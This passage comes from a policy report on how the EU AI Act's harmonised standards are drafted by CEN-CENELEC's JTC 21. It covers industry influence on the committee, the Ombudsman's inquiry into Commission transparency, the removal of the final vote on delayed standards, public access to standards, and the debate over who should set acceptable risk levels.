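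Neither count shows who votes. Industry has a clearer majority in the national committees that publish their members, with more than half of the members in France and Britain and 30 of 52 in the Netherlands. Civil society had two of the 89 members in Britain. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, although a head of delegation has to present the national committee's agreed position.

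Industry does not always win. According to an expert who worked on both the international and the European standards, large American companies pushed JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management under the Act. The dispute delayed work by more than a year, but the companies lost. The same expert said that JTC 21 had also challenged the international definition of risk, which would have let companies weigh profit against people's rights. The Commission had sided with the critics in both cases, so the outcomes may reflect its influence more than the balance inside the committee.

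### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Ombudsman investigates complaints of maladministration by EU institutions. She has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, so Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the Commission on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents. It also asked for a better balance of interests, with rules like those for the expert groups that advise the Commission on new laws.

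The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* opened the inquiry on 26 September 2025. In this letter, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho put 13 questions to the Commission and asked to inspect documents, including a list of members with their affiliations. She was particularly concerned that the Commission had earlier said it was "not responsible for the content" of the standards or for how CEN and CENELEC produce them. That statement was hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*, in which the EU Court of Justice relied on the Commission's detailed monitoring of the work.

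The European Commission replied on 12 February 2026. It now recognised a "central role" before, during and after the drafting, and described what its staff do:

- Seven officials had registered as observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act.
- In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with the level of technical detail, with the scope of the standards and with how the standards fitted together.
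- The Commission's own staff will assess the finished standards, a task it often gives to outside consultants. They will use a checklist that requires, for example, reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

The Commission rejected the expert-group rules because they require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone from a company that provides AI systems. This is a good reason not to copy the conflict rule, but it does not explain why members could not declare their employers. The Commission said it held no documents showing the experts' affiliations, because the platform lists only the national body that appointed each person. It also argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. That argument is much stronger for drafts, which national bodies sell, than for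 a list of employers.

In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, Anjinho wrote that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the work and tries to include different groups. But she considered transparency unresolved, and asked for a meeting before 16 June on whether the Commission has legal means to demand more transparency.

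The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to the public record of the case, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that its review of the standards was meaningful, and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use "the means at its disposal" to get the standards bodies to open up their procedures, and made a series of suggestions. She announced the outcome on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

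Both sides can cite this decision. The Commission did not break the rules of good administration, but those rules do not require it to obtain a list of who writes the standards. The Ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, so the members' affiliations will stay private unless CEN and CENELEC change their policy or legislators require them to.

### Publishing without a final vote

In October 2025, while the inquiry was under way, CEN and CENELEC removed the formal vote on delayed AI standards that pass the public enquiry, which had been one of the checks on the text. In the same package, they asked JTC 21 to set up small groups of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working group would then receive each text for information and final comments.

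Skipping the formal vote probably saves a few months per standard. EN 18286, which had to go through the vote, passed it about four and a half months after its enquiry closed, but much of that time went into answering comments, which the shortcut still requires. By October 2026 the Commission had not cited any AI standard that had skipped the vote, so the decision had not yet benefited companies.

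The drawback is that the published standard can differ from the draft countries voted on. Suppose a draft passes its enquiry with a clause requiring companies to test for bias in every group of users. During the revision, the editors accept a comment that limits the clause to groups for which the company already has data. A country that objected could normally vote against the revised text, but under the shortcut it has to rely on its experts to notice the change and stop it in the working group.

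The small groups add to this problem. Choosing people who are already active is the quickest way to finish a draft, but it favours organisations that could afford to take part. ETUC reports that some experts in the working groups raised concerns about the decisions, and that the chair of JTC 21 prepared an implementation plan meant to address those concerns. CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* records a similar warning from the consumer body that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency.

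The shortcut is easier to defend for a standard on logging than for one on risk management or bias, where a small change in wording can alter who gets protection. The Commission still checks whether every text fits the law before citing it, but a weaker clause may fit just as well.

### Who may read the standards

In 2018 two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mainly on the safety of toys. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, and the EU's General Court upheld the refusal. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment.

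The Court reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the rule of law requires free access to the law. People may need to read a standard to find out whether a product meets the legal requirements. The Court therefore found that the public interest in disclosure outweighed the commercial interests. Its ruling concerned a request for documents, so readers still have to request access to a standard. The Court did not abolish copyright in standards or order anyone to publish them online.

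The Commission now accepts that it must disclose harmonised standards, but only once it has cited them in the Official Journal, because until then they have no legal effect. A start-up founder can now request EN 18286 from the Commission instead of buying it, but the draft standard on risk management is still for sale.

The public therefore gets access only when it can no longer influence the text. The Commission points out that anyone may comment during the public enquiry, but a member of the public in Germany would have had to buy the draft on risk management first. The Commission itself has permanent access to draft standards (CEN, 2026). Anjinho noted in April that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to minutes, agendas and lists of participants.

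Free access also raises the question of who will pay for the work, because national bodies earn money by selling standards. Orgalim, which represents European technology industries, has asked for a "financially viable" solution.

The European Commission has proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the proposal includes new requirements on transparency and inclusiveness, and also addresses access to standards and common specifications. Adach writes for OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology and welcomes the proposal. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, so it will probably come too late for most of the first AI standards.

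### The case for a public decision

Critics of the system do not generally object to engineers writing technical rules. Their argument has four steps:

1. Deciding how many people a product may harm, and which people, is a choice between values.
2. A cited harmonised standard is part of EU law.
3. People who make such choices in law should answer to the public, which can see how they decided and remove them.
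4. The members of JTC 21 meet in private, voters cannot remove them, and many work for companies that will have to follow the result.

The AI Act strengthens the argument because it covers fundamental rights as well as safety. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, accept that standards can encourage good practice. But according to Corporate Europe Observatory, they also observe that nobody had previously used harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC sees an advantage in leaving technical details to standards, since laws would otherwise become even more complex, but she would not let private organisations make decisions about fundamental rights.

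The critics disagree about the remedy. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, suggests that the Commission write common specifications for safety and rights concerns that harmonised standards leave out. It also proposes a public benchmarking institute to take up questions that JTC 21 avoids or answers badly. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* calls for independent oversight with more public participation.

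The European Disability Forum's deputy director, Alejandro Moledo del Río, went further at a hearing in March 2026. He argued that the EU should not outsource harmonised standards at all, according to a summary by the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body. He wanted an accountable body with balanced representation to develop them, and named the US Access Board and Accessibility Standards Canada as models for accessibility standards.

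JTC 21's draft on risk management leaves each provider to decide how much risk is acceptable, so the committee is not imposing its own level. Providers are even less accountable to the public than the committee is. A critic can fairly object that declining to set a limit is also a choice about risk, and one that suits the companies helping to write the standards.

### What the defenders answer

Defenders say that elected institutions keep control before and after the standards are written. Parliament and the member states wrote the Act, the Commission decides which standards to request and which to cite, and a member state or Parliament can still object afterwards.

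This control works well when a standard conflicts with the law. Once the Commission had rejected ISO/IEC 42001, support in the committee could not have given it a presumption of conformity. The control works less well on the level of risk, because the law contains no figure that an official could use to show that a standard is too lenient. The Commission also says it may not interfere in a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. Parliament's right to object has the same weakness, and using it would take technical staff and time.

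The defenders also argue that the people who know how AI systems fail mostly work for the companies that build them, and that the Commission's dozen reviewers could not easily replace more than 200 experts. They add that companies have to be able to apply the standards, and that a standard written without the companies' help might prescribe a test that nobody can run.

Industry's expertise is a strong reason to include it when a committee designs a test, but a weaker reason to let it choose the limit. British regulators set the highest tolerable risk of death for workers and the public, although factory owners knew far more about their own machines. The Commission also weakens the argument for relying on industry's expertise when it says that its own staff can judge whether a finished standard protects people adequately. Officials who can make that judgement could probably help to set a limit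 too.

Moving the decision to a public body would make corporate influence easier to see, because legislators vote in public and have to defend the result. It would not remove that influence, since companies lobbied heavily over the Act itself. The process could also take years, and governments that disagree about an acceptable error rate might settle on wording as vague as the Act's.

### Which decisions each side would leave to whom

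The two sides agree on more than their language suggests:

| Decision | Critics | Defenders of the present system |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms and rights the law covers | Parliament and the member states | Parliament and the member states |
| How to measure a risk | The committee, for ETUC and ANEC; a public body, for the European Disability Forum | The committee |
| How much risk is acceptable | A public institution | The provider, following the standard's procedure, with authorities able to challenge it |
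| Whether the standard satisfies the law | The Commission; ANEC wants a permanent team from several disciplines | The Commission's own staff |

The main dispute is about the third row, but the second row can also involve political choices. In the triage example, a committee might specify that companies compare their software with the average nurse. That comparison, though written as a measurement method, largely determines how many missed patients are acceptable. In a clause on statistics, the committee might also choose between requiring equal error rates for every ethnic group and requiring that no group be worse off than before, which is just as political.

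A committee could mark such choices in its drafts and send them to the Commission with the arguments for each option. Engineers would still write the test, and the Commission would have to choose the baseline publicly and give reasons. The Commission could already do part of this in its standardisation requests, and ANEC has asked for clearer ones. In its request for the AI standards, the Commission did not specify how much risk the standards should allow.
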